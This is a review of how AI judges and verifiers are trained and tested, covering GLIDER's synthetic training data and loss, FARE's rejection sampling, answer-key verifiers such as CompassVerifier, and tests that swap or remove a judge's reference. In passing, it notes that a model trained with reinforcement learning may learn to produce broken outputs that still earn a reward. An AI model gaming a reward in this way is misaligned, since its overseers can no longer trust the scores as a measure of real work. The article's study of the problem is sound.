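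Splitting the list of fields at "and" works for two fields, because "input and context" becomes "input" and "context". But "gold answer, input and context" also becomes only two pieces, "gold answer, input" and "context", so half the time the code targets the gold answer and the input together. With all four fields, the target is either the response alone or the other three together. Grouping fields this way was probably a mistake, since the code calls the result `field_to_evaluate`, in the singular.

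Each of the 15 combinations has a probability of 2/30. If a combination contains one field, it adds 2/30 to the probability that this field is the target. Otherwise, it adds 1/30 for each of its two pieces.

| Fields in the record | Response alone | Context alone | Input alone | Gold answer alone | Several together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
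| Three | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (thirtieths) | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Probability | 30% | 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 100% |

Choosing evenly among the fields in each combination would have given each field a 25% share. The response gets a larger share because it comes last in every list that includes it, so the cut always separates it from the other fields.

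The cut also rules out some tasks. Of the 32 possible pairings of one target with a set of evidence fields, the code can produce 21. The response can be the target with all eight sets of evidence, the context with five, and the input and the gold answer with four each. The gold answer is never the only target when the record contains both the input and the context, which is the pairing needed to check an answer key against its documents. The pairing for context sufficiency, where the judge scores the context using the input and the gold answer, comes up once in 30 draws, and even then the metric may be unrelated to sufficiency.

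These probabilities apply before any filtering, and the final data had a different mix. The code picks the three scales equally often, so each score on the 0–1 scale should be 2.5 times as common as each score on the 1–5 scale. But Deshpande and colleagues report about 10,000 examples per score on average for every scale. Whatever evened out the scores could also have changed the share of each target. The researchers also added the pairwise examples, all of which compare responses, and 11,200 examples from eight existing datasets on subjects such as toxicity and financial questions.

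### What the random targets can teach

A judge that ignored the criterion and guessed the target from the fields in the record would be right in 63% of cases, compared with 100% if the response were always the target. In 27% of the draws there is only one field, so the guess is always right. In the rest there are two equally likely targets, so it is right half the time. With random targets, the judge therefore needs the criterion to identify the target reliably.

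Each field's tag is also chosen at random from 15 possible names, so the model can't rely on a familiar label such as MODEL OUTPUT. It has to find the name in the criterion and match it to a tag in the record. This helps users who want to choose their own tags.

However, training penalizes a judge for scoring the wrong field only if that field deserves a different score. The prompt tells Llama to keep the input, the context and the response consistent with the rubric, whichever of them is the target. If the response should get 1 for clarity, Llama may well write an unclear context too, and a judge that scored the context by mistake would still give the right score. Records that pair a clear context with an unclear response would be better for training the judge to score the right field, but the code produces them only by chance.

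The prompt always asks for a factually correct gold answer, even when the gold answer is the field being scored and is meant to get the lowest score. Llama can follow both instructions if the metric is fluency, by writing a correct answer in clumsy prose, but it has to break one of them if the metric is accuracy. The prompt also asks for contexts that are accurate to their domain. The data therefore probably contained few incorrect gold answers or inaccurate contexts, which are among the main faults a judge of these fields needs to catch.

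### Checking the examples

Llama-3.1-70B also checked the examples it had written. The checking prompt gave it the rubric, the record and both verdicts, and told it to correct the score and the reasoning if they were wrong. This can catch careless errors, but the model is likely to repeat any misunderstandings it had when writing the examples. Including the original score in the prompt may also have made the model more likely to agree with it.

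The researchers then checked the data by hand and removed examples with incorrect rubrics. In all, they removed 18,258 examples, nearly 14.6% of the generated data, for problems such as duplicates, scores that weren't whole numbers, and stray formatting. These figures imply that Llama wrote about 125,000 examples, of which about 107,000 remained. Most of the listed problems concern format, so the filter could have left many wrong scores in place.

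Llama also tended to abbreviate long texts, sometimes inserting a note that thousands more words belonged there. The researchers filtered out these texts as well. The lengths requested in the code average about 3,500 tokens, but the finished pointwise examples averaged 608 words, including GLIDER's standard instructions, and the longest had 6,523. GLIDER's training therefore included few long documents.

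Three people then answered yes-or-no questions about each example in a random sample of 100. The paper calls these reviewers expert annotators, but the requirement was fluent English and either a degree or at least 25 completed annotations.

| Question | Average share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the text understandable? | 95% |
| Is the rubric free of ambiguity? | 88% |
| Does the reasoning in the right verdict suit the task? | 91% |
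| Is the score in the right verdict the most appropriate one? | 87% |
| Is the score in the wrong verdict actually wrong? | 98% |

Llama was better at writing wrong verdicts than right ones, which makes sense because a scale has more wrong scores than right ones. If the 87% holds for all the generated data, GLIDER was trained on around 14,000 examples with questionable scores. The paper doesn't give separate figures for each target. A random sample of 100 would include only about 17 examples with the gold answer as the sole target, too few to show whether those were worse.

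### Two stages of training

The researchers started from Phi-3.5-mini, a general-purpose model from Microsoft. In the first stage, they trained it for one pass through the data to reproduce the right verdicts.

The second stage also used the wrong verdicts. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*<sub>+</sub> the right verdict and *y*<sub>−</sub> the wrong one, each with its reasoning. Let π be the probability that the model assigns to a verdict, and π<sub>0</sub> the probability it assigned at the end of the first stage. Define

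*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

which is positive if the second stage has made the verdict more likely. The loss, whose gradient appears in the paper, is

*L* = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>−</sub>)) − σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>+</sub>)) − α log π(*y*<sub>+</sub> | *x*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is 0.1 and α is 1. Training tries to make *L* as small as possible. The first term shrinks as the wrong verdict becomes less likely, and the second lowers the loss as the right verdict becomes more likely. At the start, both σ values are 0.5. If the wrong verdict becomes about 22,000 times less likely, which is possible for a text of many words, its σ value falls to 0.27.

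The σ curve flattens out, so an example has less influence through these terms once the model has changed a lot on that example. Deshpande and colleagues chose this method, APO-zero, because it handles noisy data better. The last term, the ordinary training loss from the first stage, doesn't flatten out in the same way, so it keeps pushing the model towards the labelled verdict even when the label is wrong.

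### Highlighted phrases

GLIDER first gives its reasoning in bullet points, then lists the words or phrases that mattered most, and then gives the score. Llama also generated these highlights for the training data, with instructions to take them from the text under evaluation and not from the criterion or the rubric.

In the Harry Potter example, GLIDER highlighted both "JK Rowling" and "George RR Martin". The second name appears only in the context, which isn't the text being scored, but highlighting it still helps a reader see which two names conflict. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that GLIDER sometimes highlights words from the wrong part of the prompt, and they did not test this extensively.

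To measure the effect of highlights, the researchers also trained a version without them, and the table includes both. The ratings column is the average Pearson correlation with the scores in the test sets, and the pairs column is the average F1 score for choosing the better of two responses.

| Judge | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.582 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.548 | 0.843 |
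| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.536 | 0.802 |
| GLIDER | 0.534 | 0.776 |
| GLIDER, trained without highlights | 0.480 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.452 | 0.784 |
| Flow Judge (also based on Phi-3.5-mini) | 0.422 | 0.719 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.328 | 0.614 |

Highlights raised the average correlation by 0.054 and the average F1 score by 0.022, but the effect varied by test. On BigGen Bench, where each case has its own detailed criteria, the correlation rose from 0.490 to 0.604. On LiveBench, where a response has to satisfy several instructions at once, F1 rose from 0.542 to 0.654. For judging whether a summary is consistent with its article, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.522. On one reasoning test, F1 fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.888.

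Deshpande and colleagues think that highlighting phrases before scoring focuses the model. That is plausible, but writing anything relevant before the score might also help. They could have distinguished the two possibilities by testing a version that wrote a longer explanation instead of highlights.

### How good GLIDER was at scoring responses

Training clearly helped, as GLIDER did much better than its base model, Phi-3.5-mini, on both kinds of task. On ratings, it nearly matched Llama-3.1-70B, the much larger model that generated its training data. It also did better than Flow Judge, another fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini.

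GLIDER tied with GPT-4o on FLASK, a test with detailed rubrics for different skills, although the paper's abstract highlights a win. The scores were 0.615 and 0.610, a difference smaller than the 0.01 margin the paper gives for GLIDER's score. GLIDER did beat GPT-4o-mini on ratings, as the launch announcement claimed, but not on pairs. More than half of its lead on ratings came from GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.231 on BigGen Bench, which is oddly low for that model. Without BigGen Bench, GLIDER averages 0.523 and GPT-4o-mini 0.488. Four of the seven correlations in the full average also come from a single set of news summaries.

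The paper also reports 91.3% agreement with humans, but this measures something different from the 0.534 correlation. Three people looked at 100 of GLIDER's outputs and judged whether the reasoning was correct (92%), the highlights relevant (91%) and the score correct (92%). The 91.3% is the average of those three figures. People who see a score with a reasonable explanation may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one, so the correlation is the better guide to how closely GLIDER's scores follow independent ratings.

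GLIDER's fine-tuning data was in one language, but the model also worked fairly well in others. On a pairwise test translated into 23 languages, it averaged 0.777, compared with 0.755 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.835 for GPT-4o. It scored 0.830 in French but only 0.626 in Greek.

### Whether GLIDER could score any field

The paper's abstract describes a judge that "can score any text input and associated context" on criteria the user defines. GLIDER may score contexts and gold answers well, but none of the paper's benchmarks test this. Each one has the judge rate a response or choose between two.

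Deshpande and colleagues retrained the model without the highlights, but they ran no similar ablation for the random choice of target or the tag names. The gains over Phi-3.5-mini could therefore have come entirely from the range of metrics and domains, the preference training and the highlights. The random targets might have made GLIDER worse at scoring responses, since the response alone was the target in only 30% of the pointwise draws.

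The two detailed examples in the paper don't settle the matter, because both tag the target as the model's output. In the Turkish example, the tagged text was actually a question, and GLIDER handled it badly. In the Harry Potter example, GLIDER succeeded with a false document, and Deshpande and colleagues conclude that it is robust to distractions in the record. One success is too little to show this, and they state in their limitations section that they did not test robustness to confusing contexts.

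The GLIDER paper also reports that the model was 95.6% accurate on a collection of common logical fallacies. It missed cases such as "People who drive big cars probably hate the environment", which the paper describes as a popular opinion that isn't strictly factual. This test concerns the content of a single text, so it doesn't show whether the judge can tell the target from the evidence. The paper doesn't mention any sound arguments in the test, and without them a judge that called everything a fallacy would score 100%.

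GLIDER scored 16.8 on ContextualJudgeBench, which is below chance. This is evidence that varying the scored field in training was not enough to make it good at using documents. But the benchmark does not directly test scoring the context, because the judge has to choose between responses, and GLIDER's pairwise training never varied the target.

Input length would also have been an obstacle in practice. The researchers limited training examples to 8,192 tokens, and Deshpande and colleagues tested the released model on inputs of up to 12,000. Patronus AI listed separate evaluators for context relevance and context sufficiency that accepted 124,000 tokens. These evaluators predated GLIDER, so they aren't evidence that the company doubted the new model, but a developer with a large set of retrieved documents would still have needed them.

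Researchers could test the effect of the random targets fairly simply by training a second copy of Phi-3.5-mini on the same number of examples, always with the response as the target, and comparing it with GLIDER on human-scored contexts, gold answers and responses. Some records should contain fields that deserve different scores under the same criterion, so that scoring the wrong field produces a visible error. The human scores would probably be the main expense, since training GLIDER took only about five hours on eight H100 GPUs.

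## Training one judge on several kinds of evaluation task

GLIDER's training data is varied because a generator produced new records. The other way to train a general judge is to convert existing evaluation tasks to one format and train on the mixture. The examples then contain real responses and often human scores, but they cover only the combinations of fields that existing tasks use.

### Judges that read a reference when there is one

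Machine translation researchers were early to train one judge on several evaluation tasks. A metric can compare a translation with the original sentence, with a human reference translation or with both, and each kind of comparison used to need its own model. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *UniTE*, trained one model on all three. Each example joins the translation to whichever other texts are available, and the model predicts a quality score. The loss for each kind of comparison is the squared difference between the predicted score and the score in the training data, and training minimises the sum of the three losses.

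The table shows agreement with human rankings (Kendall's tau, times 100), averaged over translations into English from seven languages.

| Training | Reference only | Original only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three formats | 34.8 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Shared first stage, then a separate model for each format | 33.8 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| Separate training throughout | 31.9 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

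The single model did best on every format, so training on one set of evidence fields helped with the others. But adding a field did not always help. A simpler model scored 33.9 with the reference alone and 33.4 with both the reference and the original. Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to the underlying language model, which was trained on inputs of at most two texts. The reference was more useful than the original. UniTE lost about 5 points without the reference, and the older metrics in *Alibaba-Translate China's Submission for WMT 2022 Metrics Shared Task* (2022) lost about 7.

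In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) applied the idea to judges of chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 105,000 questions, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The reference changed GPT-4's scores for most pairs. They then trained judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters on these judgments. In a smaller experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 3,500 examples, they varied whether the training data included references. The table shows how often the judge agreed with GPT-4.

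| References in training | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Always | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| In some examples | 76.9% | 80.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a judge trained in one format, with or without reference answers, does poorly in the other, but their figures support this only for the judge trained without references. That judge made poor use of a reference when given one, and leaned towards the first answer on 29% of pairs instead of 20%. The judge trained with references did almost as well without them. Training on a mix of the two formats gave the best result in both, though by 1 point at most.

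### 102 tasks in one text format

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge from Google. They collected 5.3 million human judgments from published research and turned them into 102 tasks, spending three to four hours on each dataset. Every example has an INSTRUCTIONS block, a CONTEXT block and an EVALUATION block, which contains the verdict that the judge must learn to produce.

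In one example, the judge must decide whether a news article supports everything in a summary. The article is about a London council that plans to sell a Henry Moore sculpture. The summary says the sculpted woman sits on a concrete plinth, a detail that isn't in the article, so the right answer is no. The CONTEXT block contains both the article and the summary, and the judge can tell which one to score only from the instructions. A developer can add any field to this format by giving it a label.

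Training raised the model's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a test of whether documents support claims, from 54.8% to 81.1%, about the same as GPT-4's 80.6%. There is also slight evidence that the skill carries over to judging whether a context is sufficient, which is not among the kinds of task that Vu and colleagues describe. FLAMe did well on Joren and colleagues' test of this, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well with a plain prompt, so FLAMe's result may be due as much to general ability as to the mixture of training tasks.

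The proportions of the training mixture also matter. Vu and colleagues trained briefly on each dataset alone and rated its effect on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, and found that some datasets hurt performance. A judge trained on a mixture weighted by these ratings reached 87.0% after 5,000 steps, compared with 86.0% for the original mixture after 30,000. But on HelpSteer, where the judge rates qualities such as coherence, the reweighted version scored 35.9, compared with 48.4 for the original. Shorter training may explain part of that loss. Still, the result casts doubt on using a mixture tuned for one kind of judging to train a general judge.

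### FARE's five tasks

Salesforce released FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators) in October 2025, in versions with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes a protocol *p*, which gives the task and the rubric, a question *q*, and a set of responses *R*. It returns a critique *c*, which may be empty, and a judgment *j*.

| Task | What *R* contains | Judgment |
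|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | two responses | the better one |
| Step-level evaluation | one response, split into numbered steps | the number of the faulty step, or −1 if there is none |
| Reference-based verification | a response and a reference answer | correct or incorrect |
| Reference-free verification | one response | correct or incorrect |
| Single rating | one response | a whole number from 1 to 5 |

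This definition includes the gold answer as a second member of *R* rather than as a separate term, and the prompt puts it in its own tags to distinguish it from the response.

The training set has 2.5 million samples. About 1.4 million came from existing collections of judgments by people and strong models, and the researchers wrote a rubric for each collection. These collections were mostly about chat and had too few verification tasks and hard reasoning problems. The researchers made the rest of the samples in two ways.

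Error injection starts from a correct tool call and breaks it. If the correct call refunds 245 dollars on an order, a program can replace the number with a word, add an argument that the tool doesn't accept, or delete a bracket. The program can record which error it introduced, so labeling the broken call doesn't require a judge.

Generate-then-grade starts with questions that have gold answers. Twelve models from six families wrote up to 20 responses to each question, and the researchers graded every response against the gold answer. They then built verification samples from single responses and pairwise samples from one correct and one incorrect response.

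### Hiding the gold answer from the judge

One gold answer can produce training data for several kinds of evaluation task. Suppose the question is how many eggs there are in seven boxes of 12, and the gold answer is 84. Two responses give 84, one gives 72 and one gives 96. Grading them against the gold answer produces four labels. The designer can use each labeled response in a reference-based task, which shows the judge the gold answer, and in a reference-free task, which doesn't. Pairing each correct response with each incorrect one also gives four pairs for comparison, again without showing the gold answer. With 20 responses, 12 of them correct, one gold answer could supply 96 pairs and 40 verification samples, two for each response.

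*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) formally defines the version in which the reference is hidden from the model. Each sample consists of a question *x*, a solution *y* and a label *c*, which is 1 if *y* matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model reads only *x* and *y* and predicts *c*, and a simple program rewards it when the prediction is right. The reference therefore affects training only through *c*.

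When the reference answer of 84 is hidden, the judge has to learn to compute 7 × 12 or find a flaw in the response. Mistakes in the answer key also do more harm. If the key wrongly gives 82, a response of 84 is labeled "incorrect". That label is still right when the task is to compare the response with the reference, but without the reference it teaches the judge that 7 × 12 is not 84.

The visible version has its own weakness. When nearly all the gold answers are correct, a judge that ignores the reference and solves the problem itself will usually give the right verdict. Such data can do little to teach a judge to follow a reference that conflicts with its own answer. Lee and colleagues found that judges failed to do this when references were swapped. In FARE's prompt, Xu and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the reference as always correct, but they did not test it with incorrect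 references.

They also chose not to have the judge write its own reference answer before grading. Lin and colleagues found that this step helped only judges that could answer enough of the questions themselves.

### Training on the judge's own correct verdicts

The training data contains correct judgments, but most have no critiques. A stronger model could write the critiques, as Llama-3.1-70B did for GLIDER, but then the trained judge would learn to imitate text unlike its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem but needs more computation. Xu and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which the judge writes several verdicts and trains on the correct ones. Each round *t* goes as follows.

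1. Take a batch of new samples, with the same mix of tasks as the whole training set. The batches had 50,000 samples for the smaller judge and 250,000 for the larger one.
2. Have the current judge, with parameters θ<sub>*t*</sub>, write *K* = 4 outputs for each sample, each with a critique and a judgment.
3. Compare the four judgments with the label. Keep one correct output at random, and discard the sample if all four are wrong. Call the remaining pairs of prompt and output *D*<sub>*t*</sub>.
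4. Train the judge to make the kept outputs more likely, starting from θ<sub>*t*</sub>:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = arg max<sub>θ</sub> Σ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*<sub>*t*</sub>, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the judge gives to output *y* after prompt *x*. The next round starts from the updated judge, so the outputs should improve as training continues.

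The filter checks only the judgment, so a judge can pass it by guessing. A sample survives if at least one of its four outputs is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>4</sup> if each output is right with probability *s*, independently of the others. If a judge flips a coin between "correct" and "incorrect", the filter keeps 94% of its samples, each with a critique that reached the right verdict by luck. With random guessing, the filter keeps 59% of samples on a scale from 1 to 5, and 32% on a ten-step solution, which has 11 possible judgments. Lucky critiques are therefore much less likely to survive in step-level data than in pairwise or verification data.

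Xu and colleagues also deleted the critique from 40% of the kept examples for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger, and asked for the judgment alone in those examples. They then sorted each batch so that training began with samples the judge had got right all four times and ended with those it had got right once. In a test with the smaller judge, sorting raised the score for finding faulty steps from 53.4 to 58.0 but made almost no difference to pairwise judging.

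Critiques affected the finished judges differently. FARE-8B averaged 66.0 on pairwise tests with a critique and 69.2 without one. FARE-20B's score for finding faulty steps fell from 84.4 to 73.3 when it had to answer without a critique or any other reasoning. Lucky critiques may partly explain the smaller judge's result, but nobody has checked how many there were.

### What the mixture taught FARE

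FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B. FARE-8B started from a base version of Qwen3-8B after a short round of preparatory training. The table compares each judge with its starting point. It reports consistent accuracy for JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call, an F1 score for ProcessBench, and plain accuracy for the other rows.

| Test | What the judge does | 8B start | FARE-8B | 20B start | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
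|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | choose between two answers to hard questions | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | the same, with more kinds of reasoning | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| RM-Bench | choose by content despite differences in style | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | choose the right use of a tool | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
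| ProcessBench | find the faulty step | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench | compare with a gold answer | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | compare with a gold answer | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Every score rose, but the gains varied widely. The largest gains on the pairwise tests were on When2Call, whose training pairs were included in FARE's data. The starting models were already good at verification with a gold answer, and there FARE-20B gained 3 points on the standard set and 1.5 on the hard one. FARE-8B did better than the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B on the hard set (78.4 to 70.9) but slightly worse on the standard set (93.2 to 94.0). FARE-8B's score on the hard set is only 7.5 points above what a judge would get by marking every response incorrect.

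The larger training mixture did little to improve the judge's ratings. On FLASK, FARE-8B's correlation with human ratings was 0.611, about the same as GLIDER's 0.615, although FARE-8B had twice the parameters and more than 20 times as many training examples. Ratings were the smallest part of FARE's data, so a large mixture evidently doesn't make up for having too few examples of a given task.

Reference-free judging improved most where the training questions resembled the test. In one experiment, the judge picked the best of ten answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to each mathematics problem. Llama's usual answer was right on 24.7% of the problems in the MATH dataset. Choosing with gpt-oss-20B raised this to 29.8%, and choosing with FARE-20B raised it to 49.9%, close to the 53.5% that a perfect choice would give. FARE's generated data included questions from MATH, though the researchers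 removed overlaps with the test questions. On CHAMP, a set of competition problems not used as a source of training data, gpt-oss-20B reached 35.9% and FARE-20B 42.2%. This gain is smaller, but it suggests that the judge learned something about checking mathematics from the hidden gold answers that it could use on other problems.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of mixing tasks. Xu and colleagues did not train a single-task version on the same amount of data, so the improvements could come from having more data. UniTE's comparison of joint and separate training is better evidence that training on one task helps with others, but it covers only translation.

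### FARE as a source of reward

Xu and colleagues also tested FARE as the verifier in reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from several subjects and varied the verifier that supplied the reward. The table gives the trained model's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

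| Verifier used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 |
| String matching | about 39.6 |
| General-Verifier, a model trained for this dataset | about 41.3 |
| FARE-8B | about 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

The paper's gain of up to 14.1% over string matching is relative, and amounts to about 5.6 points. That is a large improvement from changing the verifier, but the experiment didn't test gpt-oss-20B, the model FARE-20B started from, as the verifier. It might have worked nearly as well, since it was only 1.5 points behind FARE-20B on the hard verification set.

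The gold answer's length also affected the reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the gold answer, up to a maximum deduction of 0.5.

The kind of question probably affects how much a model verifier helps. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers as sources of reward. The choice made little difference when most answers were numbers or simple expressions, but it mattered a lot when the answers were complex mathematical objects, which rule-based verifiers often fail to recognise as equal.

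### Verifiers trained for one task

Some developers train a judge only to compare responses with gold answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such judges, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 43,204 examples. They collected responses from 19 models, had GPT-4o label them twice, and had people check the disputed and difficult ones. To teach the judges to recognize equivalent answers, they rewrote each mathematical answer in three to five other forms and relabeled multiple-choice options with numerals instead of letters.

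Tests by Chen and colleagues show that training a judge to use references for one task can help little with another. JudgeLM had learned to score the quality of answers using a reference as a guide. When it had to mark answers as correct or incorrect instead, the 33-billion-parameter version was right 52% of the time. The smallest xVerify model was right 97% of the time, as was GPT-4o, which had no special training. The test questions came from the same pool as xVerify's training data, but results were similar on seven unfamiliar datasets, where JudgeLM was right 46% of the time and both xVerify and GPT-4o were right 96% of the time.

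In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) focused on the cases that verifiers get wrong. They started from 1.3 million responses, removed those on which several weaker judges agreed, and had experts explain the errors in a sample of the rest. One recurring error involves questions that ask for an expression to be simplified. If the question is to simplify 6/8, the response "6/8" equals the gold answer 3/4 but should still fail. A verifier given only the two answers can't detect this, so it needs the question as well. Extra training on rewritten formulas and on recurring errors raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5% on the researchers' own benchmark.

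CompassVerifier has a third label, "invalid", for refusals, endless repetition, cut-off responses and faulty questions. General models are poor at spotting these cases. The label matters in reinforcement learning because, without it, a model may learn to produce some kinds of broken output that earn a reward.

The next table compares accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, with each verifier using its own prompt. The figures for xVerify and CompassVerifier come from Liu and colleagues.

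| Verifier | Parameters | Trained for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.5 billion | verification | 77.9 |
| FARE-8B | 8 billion | five tasks | 78.4 |
| xVerify-8B | 8 billion | verification | 83.2 |
| FARE-20B | 20 billion | five tasks | 85.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 3 billion | verification | 87.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 32 billion | verification | 89.7 |

Xu and colleagues write that FARE beat all the baselines they report on this set, but those baselines did not include the specialised verifiers. A developer who only needs to check answers against a key would do better with the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier than with either version of FARE. The CompassVerifier makers' figures seem trustworthy, since Yan and colleagues measured 87.9 for its largest version in their own test. Researchers were still using CompassVerifier in August 2026, when *E³-Orch* (2026) printed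 its grading prompt. FARE's advantage is that the same model can also compare two responses or find a faulty step.

### Rule cards, rubrics and tools in 2026

Recent work has added to the judge's instructions as well as its training. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are the same answer depends on the question and the grading rule. Their system does not change the model's parameters. It records recurring errors on "rule cards" and turns a card into code or an extra instruction only if replaying earlier cases produces no new mistakes. It beat earlier verifiers by a large margin on four benchmarks, and developers can read and edit its rules, which they cannot do with trained parameters.

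For questions without a gold answer, several teams now train judges to use a rubric written for each case. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses one model to write the rubric and another to decide whether the response meets each criterion. If *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 when the response meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that criterion's weight, the score is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *a*<sub>*k*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

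The first three criteria of the firmware rubric have weights of 5, 5 and 2. On these three, a response that names version 2.14 and tells the customer to check the current version, but puts the upgrade after the patch, scores 7/12, or 0.58. The weights must be positive, so the fourth criterion, which took away 8 points for recommending the patch straight away, would have to award points for not recommending it.

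*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) adds tools to this design so the judge can gather evidence missing from the record. The judge, called ReVeR, chose the preferred response more accurately on average than rubric-based judges that compare two responses directly. The paper also lists the open datasets for training rubric judges. Six earlier ones have between 14,000 and 130,000 examples, far fewer than FARE's 2.5 million, and none includes tool use. The paper found that rubric quality, preference accuracy and usefulness in training are separate properties, so a high score on a judging benchmark doesn't guarantee a good reward.

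### Which fields each recipe covers

| Recipe | Text the judge scores | Input | Context | Gold answer | Criterion or rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTE | a translation | in some examples | no | in some examples | none |
| JudgeLM | two responses | yes | no | in some examples | fixed |
| FLAMe | depends on the task | depends on the task | in some tasks | the format allows it | written for each task |
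| GLIDER | any field | in some examples | in some examples | in some examples | written for each example |
| xVerify | a response | yes | no | always | fixed |
| CompassVerifier | a response | yes | no | always | several grading prompts |
| FARE | one or two responses | yes | no separate field | in one task of five | written for each source dataset |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | a response | yes | no | no | written for each question |

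None of FARE's five tasks has a separate field for context, but documents can still appear in the question or the response. The training data includes reading-comprehension questions, whose passages can only go in the question. It also includes code-retrieval examples in which the judge decides whether a programmer would need to edit a retrieved function. This is a context-relevance task, but the prompt puts the function where the response would go, and the rubric describes it as "provided by the assistant".

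A developer could use this method to score a document for relevance, or put the documents in the question to check a response for faithfulness. How well either would work is unknown. The FARE paper does not include a score on ContextualJudgeBench, although the benchmark came out seven months earlier and Austin Xu and Shafiq Joty worked on both.

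## Testing whether a judge uses its fields, and correcting for its errors

A judge can give the right verdict without using every field in its prompt. If most responses in a test are correct, a judge that passes nearly everything gets a high accuracy score. A judge that has learned who wrote Harry Potter can grade "J. K. Rowling" without using the gold answer. To test whether a judge uses a field, a developer can change only that field and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

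### Four changes to a record

The table uses a record in which both the gold answer and the response are "J. K. Rowling", and the criterion is whether they agree.

| Change | What a sound judge does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gold answer | Reports that it cannot compare | It passes the response anyway |
| Replace the gold answer with "Shere Khan", from another case | Fails the response | It still passes the response |
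| Rename the gold answer's tag, in both the record and the criterion | Gives the same verdict | The verdict changes |
| Move the gold answer below the response | Gives the same verdict | The verdict changes |

Removing a field is the hardest of these tests to interpret. A judge that can only return "correct" or "incorrect" cannot report that a field is missing, so it may rely on parametric knowledge and still do fairly well, as Qwen3-32B did on VerifyBench. Replacing the field is more informative because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will then tend to reach the wrong verdict, as in the swapped-reference experiment described earlier.

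The number of verdicts that should change depends on the test set. If a judge passed 60% of the responses, replacing every gold answer with an unrelated one should turn nearly all of those passes into fails, changing about 60% of the verdicts. Renaming or moving a field should change none. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the developer should also run the original prompt twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

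Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran removal and replacement tests on judges that label an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. In the rows from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, half of the answers copy the reference and half contradict it. Replacing the reference with an unrelated one should therefore change half of the verdicts, but it changed at most 5%. In the rows from ASQA, whose questions have several valid answers, half of the answers copy the reference and half cover only part of it. The replacement should have changed every verdict, but it changed only 34% to 50%.

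The test, rather than the judges, may explain this. Each question supplies two rows with the same reference, so if the test took each new reference from the next row, only every second row would have received a different one. That would cap the changes at 50% on ASQA, the rate Claude Opus 4.6 reached, and allow almost none on TruthfulQA, where the affected answers were already unsupported. This is a guess, but it fits another of Zhang's results. Removing the reference cut the judges' accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 97% to between 55% and 75%, which should not have happened if they ignored it. Anyone running a replacement test should check that the new field comes from a different question.

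### What each field adds

Machine translation researchers tested judges this way early on. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave language models the original sentence, a human reference translation, both or neither, and had them score translations. The table shows how often the judge ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters did.

| Judge | Translation only | With the original | With the reference | With both |
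|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.9% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
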